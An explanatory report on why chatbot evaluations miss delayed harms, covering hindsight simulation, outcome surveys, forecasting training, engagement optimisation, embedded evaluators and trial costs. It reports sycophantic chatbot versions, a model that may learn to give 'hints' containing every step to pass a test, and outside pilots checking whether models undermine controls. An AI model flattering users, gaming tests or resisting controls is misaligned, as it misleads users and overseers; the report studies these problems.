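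The team calculated its p-values as if the participants were independent. But the replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question got the same answer. This makes the study closer to a comparison of ten scenarios than of 200 conversations. The second chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, so the direction of the result is fairly certain for this kind of shop.

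### How far the shopping result extends

The median participant finished in under five minutes and learned the outcome during that time. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the product. The result shows that people rate a chatbot differently once they know whether it misled them, but not that simulation can predict how they will feel after a year.

The team's mathematics shows why the length of the simulation matters. Let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less each later day counts than the day before. If a simulation covers *N* days after the conversation, the share of the possible value that it could miss is at most:

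γ^(N+1)

With γ at 0.99, a one-week simulation could miss up to 92% of that value, and a one-year simulation up to 2.5%. Whether a product has the right feature can be determined immediately, but the effects of losing a skill or a friend are spread over years.

The chatbots were also small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters, and all their training feedback came from simulated customers. To check the simulated judge, the team had 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 26%. The check also covered only shopping, where it is fairly clear what a customer should want.

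There is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond shopping. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback. Its improvement on a test of sycophancy was much smaller. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern as the shopping chatbots, but they were tested on similar simulated choices between three options.

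Hindsight can also leave out the alternatives a person never tried. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. The simulated outcome covered only the purchased product, so it didn't reveal the cheaper option. Similarly, someone who stays in a job on a chatbot's advice may be content and never learn what another employer would have offered.

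### From 100,000 conversations to 180 labels

Real outcomes would remove the need for a world model, but few conversations produce one that a developer can use. Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on how personal decisions turned out six months later:

100,000 conversations × 6% that seek personal guidance = 6,000

6,000 × 60% whose users follow the advice = 3,600

3,600 × 10% who answer a survey after six months = 360

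360 × 50% who can link the result to one conversation = 180 usable labels

The first two percentages are close to figures from Anthropic and the British advice trial, and the last two are invented. If 1% of users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same conversations would produce 1,000 ratings on the first day.

A survey after two days already loses many cases. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a browser extension that prompted users for a second rating when it detected an email resembling an earlier chatbot conversation. Of the 182 conversations recorded from eight paid participants, 71 (39%) received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Some of the late judgements were clear, as when a participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one replied that the policy no longer existed. But 69% of the recorded conversations were about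 homework, and a matching email did not prove that the person had acted on the chatbot's answer.

Even 180 labels are weak evidence of which advice was better, because so much else affects people's lives. Suppose candid advice leaves 75% of users in paid work after six months and flattering advice leaves 70%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,280 people for each kind of advice, or 2,560 labels. At 180 labels per 100,000 conversations, the company would need about 1.4 million conversations.

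A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many. However, this would answer only one question about one kind of advice, and attrition could reverse the answer at any sample size. Suppose the real difference is larger, and 1,000 people receive each kind of advice:

| | Candid advice | Flattering advice |
|---|---|---|
| In paid work after six months | 700 | 600 |
| Out of work | 300 | 400 |
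| Replies from people in work | 70 (10%) | 60 (10%) |
| Replies from people out of work | 30 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Success rate among replies | 70% | 75% |

In this case, people who ended up out of work after flattering advice are embarrassed and reply half as often. Flattery therefore appears to work better, although it left 100 more people out of work. Training on these replies would make the chatbot more flattering.

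By the time the replies arrive, the company may also have released two or three new versions of the chatbot. It can still use the old labels to train a reward model that predicts how advice will turn out. But the new chatbot may write advice unlike anything in the old data, and the predictions could then fail in the same way a surrogate index can.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, write that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour because so much else influences users, and that diary and panel studies are hard to scale. Any evidence from these studies usually comes after developers have built the model and rarely affects its training.

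### Dividing one outcome among many decisions

A person may consult a chatbot 30 times before quitting a job, and also talk to a partner, a friend and another chatbot. If quitting goes badly, the developer has one bad outcome and 30 replies that might have contributed to it. Penalising all 30 would also discourage the good ones.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated business, where a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. If it fails to deliver a restaurant's full order, the restaurant may cut its orders weeks later. The researchers first tried optimising a daily score for restocking individual products. The daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell, because the restocking decisions also affected delivery fees, the age of the stock and the cash left for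 later days.

The team then used the simulator to restore a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run, and had the model continue from there four times. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if its final profit exceeded that of the earlier run, and 0 otherwise. Because all the continuations had the same past and the same later chance events, the team could attribute differences in profit to the model's decisions after that morning.

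In a business that the model had not trained on, the trained version kept its commitments to customers more consistently. It withdrew protection against missed deliveries an average of once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained version. Both versions lost money. The trained version lost $1,489 less on average, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true gain could be zero. More consistent decisions did not clearly produce a better outcome, even with a perfect record of what happened.

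When a user resigns after talking to a chatbot, no one can observe what they would have done if it had replied differently. A randomised trial is the nearest substitute, but it compares whole versions of a chatbot, not the 30 individual replies that one person received.

### Choosing replies that bring people back

Return visits are much easier to collect. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research used signals from users' behaviour to make a companion chatbot more engaging. The chatbot generated four candidate replies to each message, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most engaging. The team trained versions of this second model on different signals and followed new users for 30 days:

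| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised 30-day retention the least, so a company that wanted to raise retention but looked only at conversation length would have chosen the wrong version.

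Retention is a later signal than the thumbs-up clicks in GPT-4o's training, but it still measures engagement rather than benefit to users. Irvine and colleagues did not report whether users were less lonely, slept better or wanted to use the app less.

Users' own ratings would not have solved the problem, because 84% of rated messages received the highest score. Selecting replies for high ratings also lengthened conversations much less than selecting for signs of engagement.

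Denton and colleagues draw a similar lesson from systems that recommend videos and posts, where training for retention can leave problems such as addiction unsolved or make them worse. Newer methods may speed up this kind of training without changing its goal. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a model that simulates how users will respond to recommendations. In one check, changing a user's past five-star ratings to one star sharply lowered the simulated interest in similar items. A simulator can therefore reflect a person's tastes without accounting for whether following them benefits that person.

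### Forecasts as the easiest case

Training on real outcomes has worked best in forecasting, where a question such as whether a candidate will win an election has a public answer by a known date and nobody needs to survey users.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and on automatically generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability *p*. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score:

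Brier score = (p − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The score rewards honest uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30.

On 1,265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better) when the team combined seven predictions for each question. The original model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices did better than all three models, at 0.151.

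Training was difficult even with clean outcomes. One common method rescaled the rewards for each question, which weakened the penalty for rare but large mistakes. The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including some at exactly 0 or 100%. Another version mixed languages and wrote gibberish. The team added penalties for such replies and trained on each question only once, because the model could memorise the answers to repeated questions.

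In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 5,120 events. Its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A separate model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, so the forecaster could not influence its own grade. Liang and colleagues did not show their world model the conversation for the same reason.

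The 2026 project avoided the wait by using events that had already happened, but after the model's knowledge cutoff, and hiding all later news. This works because an election has the same result whatever the model predicts. Advice, however, can change what a person does. An old record shows what happened to someone who received one piece of advice, but not what would have happened if a new model had given them different advice.

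Later projects have extended the method:

| Project | How it uses outcomes |
|---|---|
| *FutureWorld* (2026) | Trains on questions that are still open and gives the reward once the answer is known |
| *AlphaBet* (2026) | Rewards a series of forecasts on different dates, with an optional notebook that the model keeps |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) | Compares five reward formulas on news questions that took 7 to 90 days to settle |

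All five formulas in the last project reward honest probabilities in theory, but they produced different forecasters. The model trained on the Brier score did best on that score, while the one trained on a logarithmic score gave probabilities that matched actual frequencies most closely. A company that rewarded a chatbot for long-term well-being would also have to choose a formula, and different reasonable choices might produce different behavior.

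A model rewarded for a single outcome can also learn the wrong lesson. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such rewards can encourage reasoning that merely justifies the outcome. People who quit their jobs recklessly sometimes find better ones, and a reward based on one such case would favour reckless advice. Forecasters can average out this luck over thousands of questions, but each chatbot user may make only one or two such decisions in several years.

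Developers can also use outcomes without retraining the model. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), which runs agents through replayed real events, one method adds a note to the agent's memory after each simulated day. The note lists the agent's earlier commitments, what happened and figures such as the number of false alarms. Because the notes are text, a company could give them to a newer model. A chatbot that gives personal advice could use the same method, but only if its users came back and reported what had happened.

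### Turning a long study into a short test

Denton and colleagues want researchers to turn evidence from long studies into measures that developers can use in training. A trial would first establish that a model's behaviour leads to a late harm. Researchers would then write a short test for that behaviour, and developers could run it on every new model without waiting to see whether the harm occurs.

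The Turkish school trial, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores and one that gave hints did not, suggests a test that would take minutes. Simulated students would ask a model for the solutions to their homework, and developers would count how often it simply supplies them. They could use the count as a release check or as part of the reward signal.

This is more practical than training directly on late outcomes, because one well-run trial can inform many models. But it is easy to derive the wrong test from a finding. The hint-giving tutor also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so the trial cannot show that hints alone prevented the harm. It would also be unsafe to conclude that students should always work alone first, since a similar requirement led to worse results in the trial with university students.

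The relation between a behaviour and a harm may also change direction as the behaviour increases, as it did for warmth and attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A test that rewarded less warmth could therefore increase attachment. The test would have to reflect the whole curve, which a trial with only two versions of a chatbot could not have revealed.

Training a model on a test can make the test even less reliable as a guide to exam results. A model that loses points for giving solutions might learn to give "hints" that contain every step. Developers can make this easier to detect by keeping some test cases out of training and having teachers read a sample of the replies. They also need to repeat the trial occasionally with a newer model to check that better test scores still go with better exam results.

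Some disagreements would remain even if the test worked perfectly. A long trial can measure what a student loses by taking a quick answer, but the student may still have a good reason to want it, such as planning to drop the subject. An adult may also knowingly choose comfort over advice. Denton and colleagues warn about paternalism in such cases and ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting and over what period.

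## Who runs these evaluations and what they cost

Developers can write a short test for a delayed harm only after someone has run the long study that reveals it. Universities and the UK AI Security Institute have run most of the long trials of chatbots, but AI companies hold the conversation records and decide which users get which version of a model.

### What developers have published

The table lists published work by five developers. A dash means the studies described above do not settle the question, though the company may have done relevant work.

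| Developer | Long user trial | Repeated log analysis | Follow-up of later outcomes | Public account of incidents | Results that can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 days, with MIT | Heavy voice users over three months | Calls to clinic patients after eight days, with Penda Health | Its explanation of the GPT-4o update | Behaviour problems found before launch |
| Anthropic | – | Rated conversations over a year | Regret that users expressed in the same conversation | METR may publish on incidents | – |
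| Google | – | – | Its health researchers recommend it | – | Its health researchers recommend pass marks |
| Meta | Seven-day A/B tests | – | Return visits | – | – |
| Chai Research | 30-day A/B tests | – | Return visits | – | – |

None of these studies came from xAI, though the company may have run some. Outside researchers ran the year-long survey of Character.AI users and the three-week trial of Replika, so neither study shows what the makers of those apps measure themselves. The law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but most harms that develop slowly fall outside its definitions of such incidents.

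Google has run longer experiments on advertisements, and Facebook ran a two-year test of clickbait filters. Google and Meta could use the same methods for chatbots.

OpenAI's recent system cards include tests of how a model replies to people in distress. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, also includes results from conversations in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies about mental health. A month later, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added another benchmark, MentalHealthBench. These tests can measure only the replies, because simulated users have no later outcomes to track.

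In May 2025, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to decide on launches. It later promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions.

A long trial of a new model cannot block that model's launch unless the company waits for the result. But OpenAI's rule allows evidence from older trials. If one had shown that a certain degree of warmth makes users dependent, OpenAI could hold back a new model that was equally warm.

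For health products, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues at Google recommend that developers and clinicians agree on numerical pass marks for each stage of development. After release, the developer would monitor the system's performance for changes, while the hospital or other organisation using it would check whether it was safe in practice. Ideally, this monitoring would eventually extend to patients' health. These recommendations do not show what Google does with its own products.

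### What embedded evaluators may examine

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The work announced so far concerns the models' behaviour and the companies' safeguards much more than what happens to users after release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit METR. METR may publish its own findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). Those findings could cover an incident that harmed users. However, Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can disclose that it made cuts and whether they seemed justified.

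The November report from this work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would apply less to a study of users, because knowing how well a chatbot's users slept, for example, would not help a rival build a more capable model.

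OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Delayed outcomes among the public appear after that period.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce can read transcripts from training and testing, but it may publish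 results only about released models.

| Evaluator | Recent or planned work | Does it follow users after release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Trials of warm chatbots and personal advice; alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for up to about a month |
| METR | AI research at Anthropic; misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It has chosen questions about past Claude conversations |
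| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models resist control | Not in this pilot |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not in this pilot |
| University groups | Trials and surveys on loneliness, learning and advice | Yes, for up to a year |

Some university trials are becoming longer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a months-long randomised trial, part of a project that runs until December 2026. The researchers want to know whether long-term AI use changes what people expect of others, and whether this affects how readily people help or harm each other.

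Outside evaluators have mostly asked for earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to receive a model shortly before its release, too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal use. Delayed outcomes, however, can only be measured after release. Even an evaluator embedded at OpenAI throughout training would have no evidence about how users were doing six months after launch.

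Better access to staff could help with both problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An assessor with access to Slack in April 2025 might have seen staff discussing ChatGPT's sycophancy before the public noticed it.

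OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Transluce says it will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. If an assessor asked for data on users after release, the public could then learn whether OpenAI approved the request.

In a separate Anthropic pilot, METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford chose questions about Claude conversations. This pilot comes closer to studying delayed outcomes, but the conversations came from only two months, and the evaluators received totals, not information about how the same people fared later.

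### A budget for a month-long trial

Suppose researchers want to repeat a trial the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues, with 2,028 people. Each person has 20 conversations and one final survey, all ten minutes long:

2,028 × 21 × 10 minutes = 425,880 minutes ≈ 7,098 hours

At £12 an hour, the rate that Kirk and colleagues paid before bonuses, participants would earn about £85,000. The other figures in this budget are assumptions:

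| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' time | 7,098 hours × £12 | £85,176 |
| Recruitment company's fee | One-third of participants' pay | £28,392 |
| Running the model | 40,560 conversations × 10p | £4,056 |
| Welfare monitoring | Staff review 1% of conversations, for 15 minutes each, at £50 an hour | £5,070 |
| Research staff | Two people for a year at £80,000 | £160,000 |
| Total | | £282,694 |

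Staff cost more than participants in this example, and the model costs very little. The welfare figure covers only reading the conversations. Somebody would also have to respond if a participant seemed suicidal at night, and having a clinician on call every night could cost far more than £5,070.

A longer trial need not cost more in participants' pay. If people used a chatbot as they liked for a year and the researchers paid them only for four 20-minute surveys, the same 2,028 people would earn:

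2,028 × 80 minutes = 2,704 hours

2,704 × £12 = £32,448

This design would also show how much people choose to use the chatbot, which can't be measured on a fixed schedule. But many participants would drop out. At the Character.AI survey's dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 34,500 people to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Paying all of them for all four surveys would cost £552,000, though the actual cost would be lower because of dropouts.

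A university would need a large grant to run a longitudinal trial of a chatbot. A developer could assign its existing users to two versions of its chatbot, so it would pay for surveys but not recruitment. Developers are therefore best placed to run such trials cheaply, but they would be testing their own products.

Grading work after its results are known costs much more per case. In the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues, 43 specialist researchers each spent 103 hours carrying out one idea, or about 4,400 hours in total. That is over 60% of the paid time in the month-long trial, which covered 2,028 people.

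Evaluators who want to stay independent also limit their sources of income. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and office space. Refusing payment reduces the pressure to please a developer, but someone else then has to pay the evaluators' salaries, which is harder to arrange for a two-year study than for a six-week one.

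### How long the results take

GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for less than two years, and research on its users took up much of that time:

| Date | Research on users | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | OpenAI launches it in ChatGPT |
| Late 2024 | MIT and OpenAI run their 28-day trial | |
| March 2025 | The team publishes its first conclusions | OpenAI releases another update |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic version |
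| August 2025 | | OpenAI replaces it with GPT-5, then restores it for paying customers |
| October 2025 | The team revises its conclusions | |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT |

The revised conclusions appeared 17 months after the launch and four months before the removal. By then, most ChatGPT users had a different model. The trial also used a different version from the one that caused the trouble in April 2025.

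The participants' conversations took up only 28 days of this delay. Analysis, writing and revision took most of the rest, so researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the analysis software before the data arrive. But publishing faster has risks, because conclusions can change, as this team's did.

Evaluators have had less time with more recent models before a successor arrived. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version of Astra, 75 days later on 17 November. A four-week trial that began on 3 September would have left nearly seven weeks for analysis before the second card appeared. A six-month trial would have ended in March 2027.

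Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by testing a feature that many models share. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, which developers will still have to set in future models, and used a version of Llama that anyone can download and keep. The next model may respond differently, but researchers could check the most important result by repeating a short version of the trial. Companies could also keep an old version running for a small random group of users, if it is safe enough.

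### Privacy, consent and ethics review

The most informative study would link people's conversations to what later happened to their work, health and relationships, but it would also create an unusually sensitive record. A conversation about leaving a job may identify the manager and the employer even if the user's name is removed. Adding a survey about depression would make a leak more harmful.

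Storing the survey answers and the conversations separately would reduce the danger. A university could hold the answers and a company the conversations, linked by a random code for each participant. The company's software would label the conversations, for example as seeking advice about work. A secure computer that neither side controlled could then combine the labels and answers, and release only averages for large groups. Researchers would still depend on the company's labels unless some participants agreed to let them read a sample of their conversations.

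Deleting old conversations protects users but makes long studies harder. Anthropic's year-long trend, for example, covers only rated conversations. Researchers who ask for consent at the start can keep the records they need and delete the rest.

But asking for consent changes who takes part. A person who hides heavy use from their family may refuse to share any of it. Children are harder to recruit because researchers normally need a parent's permission, and a child may not want the parent to know about the chatbot. Both month-long trials of chatbot behaviour recruited only adults.

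University researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before experimenting on people, while companies can often run an A/B test without it. A company might change a chatbot's personality for millions of people in an afternoon, but a university could wait months for permission to study the same change in 500 volunteers. Review is meant to protect volunteers, who might become dependent on a chatbot they would not otherwise have used. A committee can require researchers to stop the trial if one group does clearly worse.

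Protecting participants can also remove the harm that researchers want to measure, as the filter on the chatbot's replies did in the British advice trial. Researchers should not drop these protections to get a clearer result. For severe harms, they may have to rely on logs and incident reports from people who were already using the product.

Companies also have commercial reasons to be reluctant to run these studies. A study that found harm could become evidence in a lawsuit or show that a popular feature is bad for users. Still, OpenAI has published estimates of distress among its users, and Anthropic has published rates of conversations that could disempower people. These reports show that both companies will release some unflattering findings, but the companies chose what to measure and when to publish, so readers can't tell from the reports whether they hold back others.

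### Fast tests, quick rollback and slow harm

Developers have a good case for testing quickly and correcting mistakes after release. OpenAI argues that no set of tests can predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones. The company began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on the Monday after its release.

Requiring a long trial before every update would delay fixes as well as mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-5 update that improved replies to people in distress. If it had needed to finish a year-long trial first, these people would have kept receiving the worse replies until October 2026.

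Critics can reply that rolling back a model does not undo the decisions users made because of it. Someone who resigned over that weekend in April 2025 did not get the job back when the model was rolled back on Tuesday. If 300 million people used the flattering version and one in a million made an irreversible decision because of it, 300 people were harmed despite the fast correction.

A company also has to notice a problem before it can roll a model back. Absurd praise for a soggy cereal cafe was easy to spot, but a slight loss of contact with friends would not prompt a rush of complaints. By the time a company discovered such an effect, the previous version might be old and have the same fault. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, for example, was also too flattering.

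Companies can release changes quickly and still study their long-term effects, because they often introduce changes to a few users first. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. It could have given them to a random half of users for three months, then surveyed both halves about sleep and time with friends. Half of the users would have waited longer for a feature that might help them, but OpenAI would have learned whether it helped.
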